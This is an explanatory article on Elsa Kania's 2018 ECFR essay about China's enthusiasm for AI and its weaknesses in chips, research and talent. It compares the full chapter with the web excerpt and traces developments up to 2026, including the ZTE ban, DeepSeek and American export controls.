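# Elsa Kania's Essay "China's Embrace of AI: Enthusiasm and Challenges"

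## What is Kania's essay, and what did it offer European readers?

"China's Embrace of AI: Enthusiasm and Challenges" is a short essay by Elsa Kania, an American analyst of Chinese military technology. The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think-tank, published it in October 2018. Kania argues that China's leaders were enthusiastic about artificial intelligence (AI) and saw it as a chance to lead in a new technology. She also shows that Chinese officials, executives and engineers spoke candidly about what the country still lacked, from advanced chips to trained researchers.

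Kania's full essay appeared as a chapter in *The China dream goes digital*, a collection by Godement, Stanzel and colleagues. ECFR also put a shortened version on its website under a slightly different title, *China's embrace of AI: Enthusiasm and challenges*. The two versions differ in ways that matter to anyone quoting Kania.

### The author

In 2018 Kania was an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a think-tank in Washington, and a doctoral student in Harvard's Department of Government. She studied Chinese military innovation in emerging technologies and had co-founded the China Cyber and Intelligence Studies Institute. In 2017 she had written *Battlefield Singularity*, a report on AI and China's future military power. In the two months before the ECFR essay, she published studies of Chinese military drones and, with John Costello, of Chinese quantum science. *The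 Elsa Kania Bookshelf* (2021), a bibliography on the website of the China scholar Andrew Erickson, dates the essay to 25 October 2018.

Close to a third of the full chapter deals with defence and security, which reflects Kania's military interests. The rest covers the civilian economy and government policy, which she also knew first-hand because she had helped translate the main policy document into English.

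### The plan and the headlines

That document was the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released in July 2017. China Justice Observer (2017) summarises its three steps. China was to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, achieve a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025, and lead the world in theory, technology and application by 2030. There were industrial targets too. According to ChinAI Archive's *The Plan*, the government wanted the core AI industry to produce 150 billion yuan of output by 2020 and 400 billion by 2025. (Some sources date the plan to 8 July. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), on which Kania worked with three colleagues, gives that as the day of completion and 20 July as the day of release.)

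Near the start of the full chapter, Kania quotes China's goal of becoming the "world's premier centre of innovation" in AI by 2030. Foreign newspapers also reported this goal.

The plan's translators were more careful about what it meant. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), by Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre compared the plan to "a Santa's list" of aims, with little on how to reach them beyond spending money. He argued that it was not a moonshot, because the American moon programme had one clear objective. He noted, though, that officials had put real political capital into drafting the plan, and he expected considerable resources to follow.

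Kania wrote the last part of that analysis, which already contains much of her later thesis. She pointed out that the drafters admitted China had produced no major original results in AI, lagged in high-performance chips for machine learning, and had no systematic design for its research and development. She still thought China might surpass the United States. The ECFR essay, published nearly fifteen months later, kept both judgments and added the views of more Chinese figures, including an internet company's chief executive and aerospace engineers.

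Press coverage was less restrained. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) complained of "numerous unfounded reports" that China had overtaken the United States. ECFR's policy paper *Harnessing artificial intelligence* (June 2019) cites two headlines from The Economist that illustrate this. In July 2017, five days before the plan came out, the magazine ran a headline suggesting that China might match or beat America in AI. In September 2018, it ran one asking whether the EU could become "another AI superpower".

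Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China, also used the term "AI superpower" in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers: China, Silicon Valley, and the New World Order*. Kania cites the book only once, in a note to her sentence about the headlines. Lee's reading of the plan was nearly the opposite of Creemers's. In 2016 a Google-owned program, AlphaGo, had beaten one of the world's best players of the board game Go while a reported 280 million people in China watched. Lee wrote that if AlphaGo was China's Sputnik moment, the plan was like President Kennedy's speech calling for a moon landing. The two disagree about whether a state plan with dozens of aims can concentrate effort as a single target can. Kania does not address this question directly. She contrasts the "AI superpower" headlines with the "keen awareness of continued challenges and shortcomings" that she finds in the remarks of Chinese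 policy and business leaders.

China's ambition for AI has since grown. In *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"*, Kong and Li (2026) write that Chinese planners once saw AI as a support for the digital economy but now treat it as a central driver of national modernisation. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati expects planners to bet heavily on AI over the next five years, but warns that they may not succeed.

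### The collection

*The China dream goes digital*, an issue of ECFR's China Analysis series, is about digital technology under Xi Jinping. Only Kania's chapter has AI as its main subject. The series uses Chinese sources to introduce European audiences to debates among Chinese experts and think-tanks, according to the catalogue entry for an earlier issue, *Grand Designs* (2017).

Contributors to the series select Chinese articles, speeches and documents, report their arguments, and comment on them, so many of the opinions in a chapter are not the contributor's own. Kania comments more freely than the other contributors, but she also relies on Chinese material. Of her 23 notes, 21 cite Chinese-language sources, and the other two cite Lee's book and a New York Times story.

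The other three chapters work in the same way:

- Katja Drinhausen covers the digital economy and online opinion. One of her sources, Du Qinghao of the Chinese Academy of Governance, counts digital sectors as more than a third of China's GDP but complains that institutional and social barriers keep data from being connected.
- Marcin Przychodniak covers technological competition between states. He reports the view of Feng Fei, a former official at a State Council research centre, that the new technological revolution for now brings China more challenges than opportunities.
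- Adam Knight covers the social credit system, a loose set of schemes for rating the trustworthiness of people, companies and government bodies. He objects to the Orwellian picture in English-language media, which in his view misses a varied debate inside China. He does not play down the consequences: by April 2018, blacklists had stopped close to 11 million people from buying plane tickets.

François Godement, then director of ECFR's Asia and China programme, wrote the introduction. He wrote that Chinese digital technology and AI had attracted "so much hype abroad" that the more modest assessments in Chinese sources made sobering reading. His first example was Kania's chapter, in whose sources "catching up" with the United States was still the goal. But he also saw in the commentaries a shared hope of restoring China to first place in the world, and he noted that the character for "strength"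 appears 12 times in a compendium of 14 short statements by Xi on AI.

Godement also observed that Chinese experts discussed technical and administrative problems openly but did not mention the party-state's own control except to ask for more of it. Kania's evidence has the same limit. Her sources are frank about chips, researchers and scattered data, which are safe subjects. They also had something to gain from frankness. Kania writes that awareness of its problems had led the defence industry to call for more government support, and an engineer who describes a shortage of talent may be making a case for funding. The admissions are not neutral, but they are still useful evidence because they come from people close to the work.

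Such public warnings have continued. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* quotes Tan Tieniu, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, cautioning against "blindly rushing" into AI and against every province and city duplicating the same projects.

### The full chapter and the web excerpt

ECFR cut the text heavily for its website. Some cuts only save space, but others remove whole topics, and two change whose opinion the reader is getting.

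| Subject | Full chapter | Web excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| China's 2030 goal for AI | Kania quotes it from the plan | Absent; the only 2030 date is for innovation in general |
| Chips | The temporary US ban on sales to the telecoms company ZTE, then Xi's call for self-reliance, a People's Daily commentary and new AI chip start-ups | The ZTE ban only |
| April 2018 symposium, a consultation on AI by a state advisory body | Kania describes it and cites it in six notes | One footnote |
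| "Taking a turn sharply to surpass" the US | A core priority for some symposium participants | A core priority for China |
| Weaknesses in aerospace AI | The view of Liu Qiang, an aerospace researcher | A statement in Kania's own voice |
| Technical safety | A paragraph on the risk of failures as AI spreads | Absent |

The clearest example of a name missing from the web excerpt is Liu Qiang, who worked for the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation. In the full chapter, Kania cites him for the claim that China suffers from bottlenecks in theory and technology and from a shortage of talented researchers in aerospace AI. The excerpt includes the same sentence without his name. It keeps a footnote to the symposium, so a careful reader could trace the claim, but most would take it for an American analyst's verdict on Chinese industry rather than a Chinese insider's account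 of his own sector, which is a different kind of evidence.

The line about overtaking the United States has a similar problem. Kania's original sentence is awkward, since it begins "For China" and only later narrows to the symposium participants who wanted China to "dare to lead". Cutting the second half makes the view of some people at a consultation look like a national priority.

The summary line at the top of the web page also leans towards enthusiasm. According to that line, China could become a true global leader in innovation "if AI technologies prove revolutionary". In the body of both versions, Kania's own condition is that China succeeds in using AI's full potential for its development. This is harder to meet because it depends on China overcoming the obstacles she has just described. For these reasons, the full chapter is the one to cite.

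### How European is it?

Kania's essay has hardly any connection to Europe apart from its publisher and intended readers. Kania never discusses Europe and gives European governments no advice. She compares China with the United States throughout. She comes closest to addressing her audience when she corrects "a common misconception among Westerners", that the Chinese state is the main driver of AI development. Elsewhere in the collection, Europe appears mostly in passing, as when Drinhausen reports a Chinese economist's remark that China's digital policy resembles that of the EU and Germany.

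Few European readers could read the proceedings of a Chinese advisory body or a white paper on AI security in the original. Kania gave them a selection with enough detail to question the headlines, and they needed it at the time. Grajewski (2019), in *China [What Think Tanks are thinking]* included the collection in a reading list from the European Parliament's research service. Grajewski introduced the list with the controversy over the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and the dilemma facing EU policymakers, who had to decide whether to treat China as a partner or a rival. Kania's findings bear on that choice because a country that depends on foreign chips is a more vulnerable rival than the headlines implied, though she leaves readers to draw that inference.

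Other institutes were less reticent. *Emerging technology dominance* (2018), a joint paper on the same reading list by MERICS, a German institute for China studies, and IISS, a British institute for strategic studies, urged Europe to "think strategically and take action" on its own competitive advantages. In *China's bold ambitions to lead in digital technologies*, MERICS presented China's digital rise as a challenge for Europe, citing Huawei's hopes of building European 5G networks as one of many examples. MERICS also called China's digital ambitions state-driven, which is hard to reconcile with Kania's correction.

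ECFR drew its own conclusions for Europe in *Harnessing artificial intelligence*, published in June 2019. The paper compares the United States, China and Europe on three inputs to AI (talent, data and hardware) and finds Europe behind. It quotes Lee's remark that Europe was "not even in the running" for a bronze medal. ECFR also found it worrying that most European countries, with the notable exception of France, did not appear to regard AI as a geopolitical matter.

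It then recommended five measures. Europe should pool anonymised data across borders. It should also invest more and spend the money better; by the paper's figures, Europe spent $4 billion on AI research in 2016, compared with $7 billion in China and $23 billion in North America. It should use the size of its market to set rules that foreign companies would have to follow, adopt AI in its armed forces without accepting lethal autonomous weapons, and teach citizens and policymakers about the technology.

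Kania's essay and the 2019 paper both describe China as still dependent on foreign suppliers for chips, but they draw on different sources. The paper's notes rely heavily on Goldman Sachs research and The Economist, and none cites a source in Chinese.

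## What did Kania say China wanted from AI, and who was driving it?

In the collection by Godement and colleagues, Kania traces China's ambitions in AI to its leaders' belief that technological backwardness once left the country weak and vulnerable to foreign powers. They conclude that science and technology will make it strong. In 2016 Xi Jinping launched a national strategy of "innovation-driven" development to bring China to the forefront of innovation by 2030 and make it a global powerhouse by mid-century. AI suited this strategy because the technology was new, and a country that moved early might lead from the start.

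China's economic growth was slowing, and Kania suggests that this could pose an existential challenge to the Communist Party's legitimacy and that this worry helps explain the emphasis on AI as a source of productivity. She cites no source for the point, but Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, similarly calls growth a key pillar of the party's legitimacy since the market reforms of the late 1970s. Unlike Kania, Zeng ranks China's aims, putting the AI economy first and treating geopolitical advantage as an add-on.

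In *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (The Diplomat, 2017), Kania wrote that China aimed to have a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, then about $148 billion, by 2030. She wrote the article just after the New Generation AI Development Plan came out.

Officials also expected AI to improve schools and hospitals. Kania calls their enthusiasm "almost techno-utopian" and notes that the same government wanted AI to tighten social control. Her full chapter says little about how, but her 2017 article mentions facial recognition, censorship and surveillance. In a later article, *China's AI Agenda Advances* (The Diplomat, 2018), she points out that "smart cities", which promised better transport and energy use, would also strengthen what the party calls social management.

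### Overtaking on the bend

Kania translates the slogan *wandao chaoche*, literally "overtaking on a bend", as "taking a turn sharply to surpass". In racing, a bend slows everyone down and gives the driver behind a chance to pass a faster car. In Chinese policy debates, the bend is a change of technology, when an established leader's experience counts for less.

Kania found the slogan in the record of the April 2018 symposium. According to Xinhua's *Top political advisor asks for improvements to consultation sessions* (2018), political advisers met there on 20 April with officials from bodies including the state planning commission and the science ministry. The slogan was already familiar, and Li Yanhong, chief executive of the search company Baidu, had applied it to AI three years earlier.

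Chinese policymakers also hoped to shape technical standards, the shared specifications that let products work together. Kania connects this hope with the wish for a first-mover advantage. China's home market is so large that a standard adopted there may spread abroad, giving Chinese companies already using it a head start.

Some people at the symposium wanted to tie AI to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure and trade links with other countries, and argued that China should give priority to speech recognition in many languages. This requires a large body of recordings and text in each language. Kania concludes that China's data advantage shrinks once its companies go abroad, because data from hundreds of millions of Mandarin speakers is of limited help to a system that has to understand Swahili or Urdu. She adds that Chinese companies building a "digital silk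 road" could gain new data as well as new customers.

In 2017 Kania listed China's "massive data resource base" among its inherent advantages. By February 2018 she thought the data might not be decisive, partly because newer algorithms needed less of it.

### A market-oriented approach?

Kania's most contestable claim is that Westerners are wrong to see Chinese AI development as primarily state-driven. She writes that China is taking "a more market-oriented approach" while also providing strong state support, but she does not say what she is comparing this approach to. She may mean that it is more market-oriented than Westerners suppose, or than earlier Chinese industrial policy was. The second claim would be much harder to show.

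Her full chapter gives the claim little support. It has no footnote, and the sentences after it mostly describe what the state does. Li Yanhong praises the government's ability to mobilise resources. Central and local authorities provide open platforms, which give developers access to software, hardware and computing power. The government offers incentives to foreign experts and expands AI teaching in universities. These examples are compatible with a lively private sector, but they don't show that the market leads.

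Kania's February 2018 article gives better evidence that companies pursued AI before the government made it a priority. Baidu opened an institute for deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, in 2013 and a Silicon Valley laboratory in 2014, but the science ministry did not add AI to its list of national "megaprojects" until May 2017. New America also noted that Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets.

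### Li Yanhong's "China Brain"

Kania's main example of companies influencing policy is a proposal that Li made in March 2015. He was then a delegate to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the advisory body that later held the symposium. Meng (2015), in *Robin Li's proposal focuses on healthcare and technology*, reported that Li was asking the government to set up a national "China Brain" project. (Robin Li is the name he uses in English.)

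According to the Chinese news report *李彦宏吁设“中国大脑”计划 推动人工智能发展* (Zhou, 2015), Li wanted state agencies to fund and lead the China Brain project, drawing on the strength of the whole nation. His models were the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the Human Genome Project. He proposed a public computing platform with several hundred thousand servers, which all participants could use to obtain data and test models. Perez, in *'China brain' project seeks military funding as Baidu makes artificial intelligence plans*, adds that Li welcomed the armed forces because they had plenty of money and wanted new technology.

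For choosing projects, Li favored "racing horses", in which many teams compete, over the state's habit of "judging horses", in which officials pick likely winners in advance. He also wanted market mechanisms to bring the results into industry. So the state would pay for the infrastructure, and companies like his would compete using it.

Kania is careful about whether Li's proposal led to the national plan. In February 2018 she wrote that the first impetus for a national strategy "may very well have come from the private sector", and that the plan resembled Li's idea, "coincidentally (or perhaps not)". In the same article she also cites AlphaGo's victory at Go, which alarmed Chinese leaders, and earlier research led by Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which the drafters built on. In the ECFR chapter she goes further and states that technology leaders helped formulate the plan.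 However, her note for that sentence cites only a March 2015 People's Daily report on Li's proposal, which was published more than two years before the plan and so cannot show who wrote it.

The companies' role after the plan's release is clearer. An advisory commission set up in November 2017 included experts from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, the voice-technology company iFlytek and the chip start-up Horizon Robotics. The government also assigned four firms to build open platforms, with Baidu taking self-driving vehicles, Alibaba's cloud business smart cities, Tencent medical imaging and iFlytek voice. These platforms are joint efforts, run by private companies with an official mandate. Li was still asking for help with them in March 2018, when he called for preferential funding and tax policies and for companies to open up their AI platforms, according to China Daily's *Voices of tech entrepreneurs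 from the two sessions* (2018).

### The case for a top-down economy

Two chapters earlier, the ECFR collection gives a quite different account. Marcin Przychodniak, an analyst at the Polish Institute of International Affairs, reports the view of Feng Fei, the former State Council researcher, that the Chinese economy is top-down. Party bodies make the strategic decisions and private companies carry them out, which makes it hard to respond quickly to markets. Przychodniak also cites Huang Qixuan of Shanghai Jiaotong University (misspelled "Huang Qixian" in the chapter), who likewise describes digital policy as state-driven but considers it a success, built on government procurement, funding, subsidies and large enterprises.

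Feng and Huang agree on the facts but not on their value. Feng's evidence is stronger because a former official who complains about central control is not simply repeating the party line. Przychodniak says the experts he read mostly start from the leadership's policies and supply a theory for them. But Feng was discussing the internet industry, biotechnology and low-carbon energy together, and one young industry can be less top-down than the economy as a whole.

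Zeng examines the case of AI and rejects the top-down view. In 2015 and 2016, before the national plan, 14 provinces announced a total of 20 AI plans. Zeng argues that the central government adopted and upgraded what local governments had begun. Many provinces then relabelled their existing plans as responses to Beijing to gain support.

The provinces' targets also suggest weak coordination. Zeng added up the 2020 targets of just 11 provincial-level governments for the core AI industry and got 344 billion yuan, more than double Beijing's target for the whole country. One industry estimate put the sector at only 57 billion yuan in 2019. Companies exploited the confusion. According to a Deloitte report that Zeng cites, at least 90 per cent of China's self-described AI companies were fakes, some of them using the label to obtain subsidies.

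This partly supports Kania. Zeng credits profit-seeking private companies with much of China's progress, and the confusion over targets is hard to reconcile with a command system. But Zeng uses "bottom-up" to mean ideas that rise from local to central government, and provincial subsidies are still state money. The evidence shows that Beijing did not command AI development, but not that the state's role was small.

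Oddly, Zeng places Kania on the other side, citing her 2017 piece for The Diplomat among works that describe a unified or "whole-of-nation" Chinese approach. That description fits the piece, in which Kania wrote of China's "state-centric approach to industrial policy" and of an attempt at an "integrated, whole-of-nation approach". But she was describing what the planners were attempting, and she doubted that AI would cure China's economic problems. Private companies have a larger role in her two 2018 articles, which Zeng does not cite, so a citation of Kania on this question should give the year. Zeng's grouping is also loose, since it includes the researcher Jeffrey Ding, whom Zeng's first footnote names as an exception to the top-down view.

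### "AI+" and the rise of DeepSeek

The mix of state and market has changed several times since 2018. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that Chinese leaders favour growth when they feel technologically behind and tighten control when they feel strong. Kania was writing in what they call the "Go-Go Era", a time of heavy investment and little regulation. From 2020 the government cracked down on technology companies, stopping the payments firm Ant Group's share sale and fining Alibaba $2.8 billion. When the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Chinese leaders saw that they had fallen behind and relaxed their control. Companies could still shape policy, within limits that the party could change. Baidu and others lobbied quietly against strict draft rules for generative AI, and the final version of July 2023 was softer.

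Singer and Sheehan also describe two forms of state support that can help even private, profit-driven companies a good deal, and that a reader of Kania's chapter could miss. Between 2013 and 2018, public bodies created an average of 238 government venture capital funds a year, and the 2017 plan steered this existing system towards AI. Regulation and censorship also kept most large Western competitors out of the Chinese market, which let domestic companies grow quickly.

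The current campaign, "AI+", aims to spread AI through traditional industries and public services. When Singer and Sheehan wrote in July 2025, it was less a detailed policy than a "policy meme", a slogan to guide officials and companies in directing resources. Local governments responded much as Zeng had described. Liaoning, a province with an old heavy-industrial base, set a target of a 100-billion-yuan AI industry by 2027. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier. State-owned enterprises and local governments took the lead in adopting AI, often despite heavy debts. Li Yanhong also supported this campaign. Jiang's *Baidu founder Robin Li casts AI as the driver* describes a People's Daily commentary in which Li presented AI as a key driver of China's growth.

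DeepSeek, a product of the market, is the best evidence for Kania's view. The company grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and was little known until its R1 model matched leading American systems in early 2025. It was not one of the four companies the government chose to build platforms in 2017, and neither were Moonshot AI and Zhipu, which also develop leading Chinese models. Alibaba, which was one of the four, makes strong models too. The state became more involved with DeepSeek after it succeeded. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that officials in Zhejiang province screened its potential investors and told headhunters not to approach its staff, and that some employees had to hand in their passports.

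### How close are Chinese models to the best?

By 2026 the gap that worried the symposium had become small. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), from the trade site ChinaTechNews, reports estimates by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence that the difference in performance was 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October the state-owned newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent.

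Other estimates measure the gap in time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's finding that Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trailed the American frontier by about four months. Mozilla also found that they cost far less to use but did worse on some tests. The figure in months is easier to interpret because a gap of a few percentage points can hide a large difference on the hardest tasks. Neither kind of estimate can account for models that American companies have built but not released.

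China has therefore roughly met the plan's first aim, to keep pace with the most advanced AI in the world. It does not yet lead in the technology, as the plan requires by 2030, but it has a better chance of leading in its use. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the United States, by relying on frontier models, could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

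Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how this could work. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*), which makes it expensive to run. Three days after the launch in July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it had run short of computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*). But the company planned to publish the model's weights so that other organisations could run it on their own machines. This could spread Chinese technology widely even while chips are scarce at home. It would do less for the trillion-yuan industry that the planners also wanted, because a developer may earn little when other companies host its model.

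## Which weaknesses did she report, and do they remain?

Kania reports that China depended on foreign chips, produced too little original research and had too few trained people. Her evidence for these civilian weaknesses is uneven. She supports the claim about chips with a newspaper story, a speech by Xi and a People's Daily commentary, and the claim about research with the April 2018 symposium. She gives no source for the talent shortage, except in aerospace.

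### The ZTE ban

Chinese officials call foundations such as advanced chips and basic software "core technologies", and China has had to buy them abroad. Kania uses the case of ZTE, then China's second-largest maker of telecoms network equipment, to show the danger of this dependence.

In March 2017 ZTE admitted that it had conspired for years to supply Iran with networks containing American equipment, and that it had shipped goods illegally to North Korea. It agreed to pay $1.19 billion in penalties. The US Commerce Department also banned ZTE from buying American technology for seven years, but suspended the ban as long as ZTE kept to the settlement.

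ZTE broke the terms within months. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*, the company told American officials that it had disciplined, or would discipline, 39 employees. It did not send the promised letters of reprimand until about a month after the bureau asked for details in February 2018, and all but one of those employees had received their bonuses.

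The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, activated the ban on 15 April 2018. ZTE had warned a month earlier that this "would effectively destroy the Company". Meyer (2018) reported in *One of the World's Biggest Phone Firms Is Stopping Operations* that ZTE could then no longer buy chips from Intel and Qualcomm or optical components from Lumentum, and that suppliers in Japan and South Korea could not provide everything it needed. ZTE ran out of stock, and on 9 May it told investors that its "major operating activities" had ceased.

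A second settlement saved the company. ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its entire board and senior leadership (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche of $1.4 Billion*, 2018). For ten years, it also had to accept a compliance team chosen by the department. The ban ended on 13 July (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. lifts ban on ZTE*, 2018), less than three months after it began.

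Kania attributes the ban only to "a violation of sanctions" and leaves out the false statements that triggered it. Washington was punishing one company for its conduct, and it could get the ban lifted by paying and changing its management.

In China the case looked like a warning to the whole country. The People's Daily commentary that Kania cites, published three days after the ban began, presented the ban as a humiliation and called for more investment in chips. On 28 May, with ZTE still under the ban, Xi stressed self-reliance in core technologies. Kania suggests that the crisis might prove to be "a pivotal moment", when China realized how much information technology, including AI, depends on chips.

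The connection with AI is her inference, because ZTE made phones and telecoms equipment and the ban is not direct evidence about the chips used to train AI models. But other evidence from 2018 supports her. A month before the ban, Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published Ding's report *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018). Ding put China's share of world semiconductor production in 2015 at 4 per cent, against 50 per cent for the United States. China relied especially on foreign graphics processing units (GPUs), the best chips for training AI. Four of the ten leading American chipmakers specialised in GPUs, compared with none of the ten leading Chinese ones. Ding thought that catching up in AI hardware might take a long time, "if it happens at all".

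The word "pivotal" is more doubtful. Meyer noted that fear of losing American components had already led to a great push in Chinese research and development. The drafters of the New Generation AI Development Plan had also admitted in 2017 that China lagged in high-performance chips. So Chinese leaders knew about the dependence before April 2018, but they learned from ZTE how quickly another government could exploit it.

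### Is the symposium good evidence?

Kania refers to gaps in "advanced research" and to the need for "major original results", but does not say that Chinese research was weak in general. "Major original results" is close to a literal translation of the wording in Chinese reports of the symposium.

Six of her chapter's 23 footnotes cite this one symposium. It took place five days after the ZTE ban began, when people were likely to be receptive to warnings about China's weaknesses. The officials present also influenced research funding, so speakers had a reason to stress the gap with the United States. There is no proof that anyone exaggerated for this reason, but relying on the symposium alone would be unwise.

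Kania also made the meeting sound gloomier than Xinhua, the official news agency, did. She writes that discussions "centred on concerns about the gap" with developed countries. Xinhua's Chinese-language report began with important breakthroughs in some core technologies, lively entrepreneurship and fast-growing leading companies. It then mentioned the gap, the shortage of major original results and the need for better infrastructure, regulation and standards. Kania used a different record, which the advisory body published four days after the meeting and which may have covered the problems at greater length.

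The same complaints came up that year at a conference of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, where one panel was devoted to China's weaknesses in AI. Zhao's *顶级专家谈中国AI“差在哪儿”* ("Top experts on where China's AI falls short") quotes Wang Haifeng, a senior vice-president of Baidu, as saying that Europeans and especially Americans had first proposed most of the mainstream theories and algorithms in use. Wang added that chips were becoming a more obvious constraint. Another speaker, Han Liqun, thought building up basic theory would take ten or twenty years. An unnamed expert recalled that when scholars proposed undergraduate degrees in AI in the early 2000s, some people considered the subject a pseudoscience.

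In December 2018 the advisory body held a session on basic research in general, where members again admitted a lack of original innovation, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering's website (CAE (2018)). This second admission adds less evidence because the setting and incentives were the same as in April.

### Tan Tieniu's lecture

A better check is a lecture that Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences gave to the standing committee of China's legislature in autumn 2018. Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, put numbers on all three of the weaknesses that Kania describes:

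- **Chips:** A market research company, Compass Intelligence, had ranked more than 100 makers of AI chips, and no Chinese company was in the top ten.
- **Research:** China published more AI papers than any other country but came 34th in citation impact.
- **Talent:** China had just over 50,000 AI professionals, against more than 850,000 in the United States.

Tan had an interest too, as he was the academy's deputy secretary-general and asked for a new centre for basic AI research. But most of his figures came from outside organisations, and he also told the legislators about strengths, saying that China had overtaken the United States in new AI patents and led the world in AI investment. He warned of overheating and a possible bubble as well, which would be odd to emphasise if he simply wanted more money.

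The citation ranking uses "field-weighted" impact, which compares the citations a country's papers receive with the world average for similar papers. Because the score is an average, a small country with a few excellent groups can score very well, while many ordinary papers can pull down a large country's score. China's rank of 34th therefore doesn't mean that 33 countries did more important AI research. Tan's count of high-quality papers is more informative. By his academy's own standard, the United States had 1,325 and China had 248.

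The talent figures come from LinkedIn, an American networking site that was much less popular in China, so they probably exaggerate the gap. Ding cites research by the Chinese internet company Tencent, which counted employees of AI companies and found about 39,000 researchers in China and 78,000 in the United States. That is a ratio of two to one instead of seventeen to one. The same research found that nearly half of the American researchers had worked for more than ten years, compared with a quarter of the Chinese.

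### "Half" of American capability

Tan also told the legislature that, according to a 2018 Oxford report, China's AI capabilities were roughly half those of the United States. Ding wrote the report and devised the index used to calculate the figure.

The index covers hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial AI sector. For each of these four parts, Ding estimated each country's share of the world total, using whatever measures were available for both. He weighted the parts equally and combined them into a score out of 100. The United States scored 33 and China 17.

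Ding called this a "first-cut estimate" and warned that the exact numbers mattered less than their relative size. Some of the measures were rough. For data, he had to use the number of mobile phone users. Data was also the only part in which China led, so the result depends on how heavily data is weighted. Ding calculated that for China to draw level, data would have to count more than four times as much as each of the other parts, which would make it over 57 per cent of the index instead of 25 per cent.

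Tan mentioned none of these reservations, so Chinese legislators heard a rough estimate by a researcher in Oxford presented as a finding. Anyone who now quotes the lecture as a Chinese admission that China is half as capable is quoting Ding. Ding's report is also not fully independent of Kania, since he thanks her for comments and credits her with his framing of China's approach to semiconductors.

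The other figures that Tan and Ding give allow a rough check:

| Measure | China | United States | US lead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI professionals on LinkedIn, early 2017 | 50,000 | 850,000 | 17 times | Tan |
| High-quality AI papers | 248 | 1,325 | 5.3 times | Tan |
| Share of presentations at a leading AI conference, 2015 | 20.5% | 48.4% | 2.4 times | Ding |
| Authors of AI papers in indexed journals | 2,267 | 4,804 | 2.1 times | Tan |
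| Researchers at AI companies | 39,000 | 78,000 | 2 times | Ding |
| AI companies, 2018 | 1,040 | 2,039 | 2 times | Tan |

Most of these put the United States at about twice China's level, so "half" was a fair description of China's AI sector relative to the American one. The gap was wider in the best research, where Kania placed it. Her account of the weaknesses therefore holds up without the symposium, although the evidence on talent depends heavily on who counts as an AI professional.

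### What the Politburo asked for

On 31 October 2018, six days after Kania's essay came out, the Politburo (the Communist Party's 24 or so most senior officials) held a session on AI. At these regular sessions, an invited expert lectures on a subject and Xi then gives a speech. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI* (2018) translates the official account. Xi called for stronger basic theory, more original innovation and better training of high-level talent. He wanted critical and core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands", and told officials to pay attention to China's shortcomings. The account does not mention chips by name.

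At the next Politburo session on AI, on 25 April 2025, Xi claimed "a comprehensive and systematic leap" in China's AI strength. The quotation comes from *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Xi also said that the country must face disparities head-on, and this time he named high-end chips and foundational software as the core technologies it had to master. He wanted China to build a system of AI hardware and software that it could control itself.

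Basic theory and talent were on the list again in 2025, but Xi discussed talent mainly in terms of education and better conditions for skilled people's work. Such speeches set priorities rather than measure weaknesses, but Xi had just praised China's progress and had little reason to invent a problem with chips.

The advisory body that held the 2018 symposium discussed AI again on 31 July 2026. Twelve members spoke, and officials from the planning commission and the science and industry ministries briefed them. China Daily's *CPPCC members discuss advancing 'AI Plus' initiative* (2026) focuses on applying AI across industry, independent innovation and safety, and does not mention a gap with the United States. The omission is consistent with the progress of Chinese models, but the article is a short official summary, and its editors may have left out unflattering comparisons.

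### Chips in 2026

Kania wrote that the 2018 ZTE ban showed how the United States might deny China the technology it needs. In October 2022 the US government targeted AI directly by limiting sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. These export controls are harder to escape than the ZTE ban because they apply to the whole country, so no Chinese company can get them lifted by paying a fine and replacing its board. For AI, the pivotal moment was arguably 2022 rather than 2018, though the ZTE ban was an early warning.

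Chinese companies kept buying American chips where they could. ETO's *Xi speaks on AI* (2025), a selection of Chinese technology news from the month of the second Politburo session, includes news of a "massive order" for the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the American limits.

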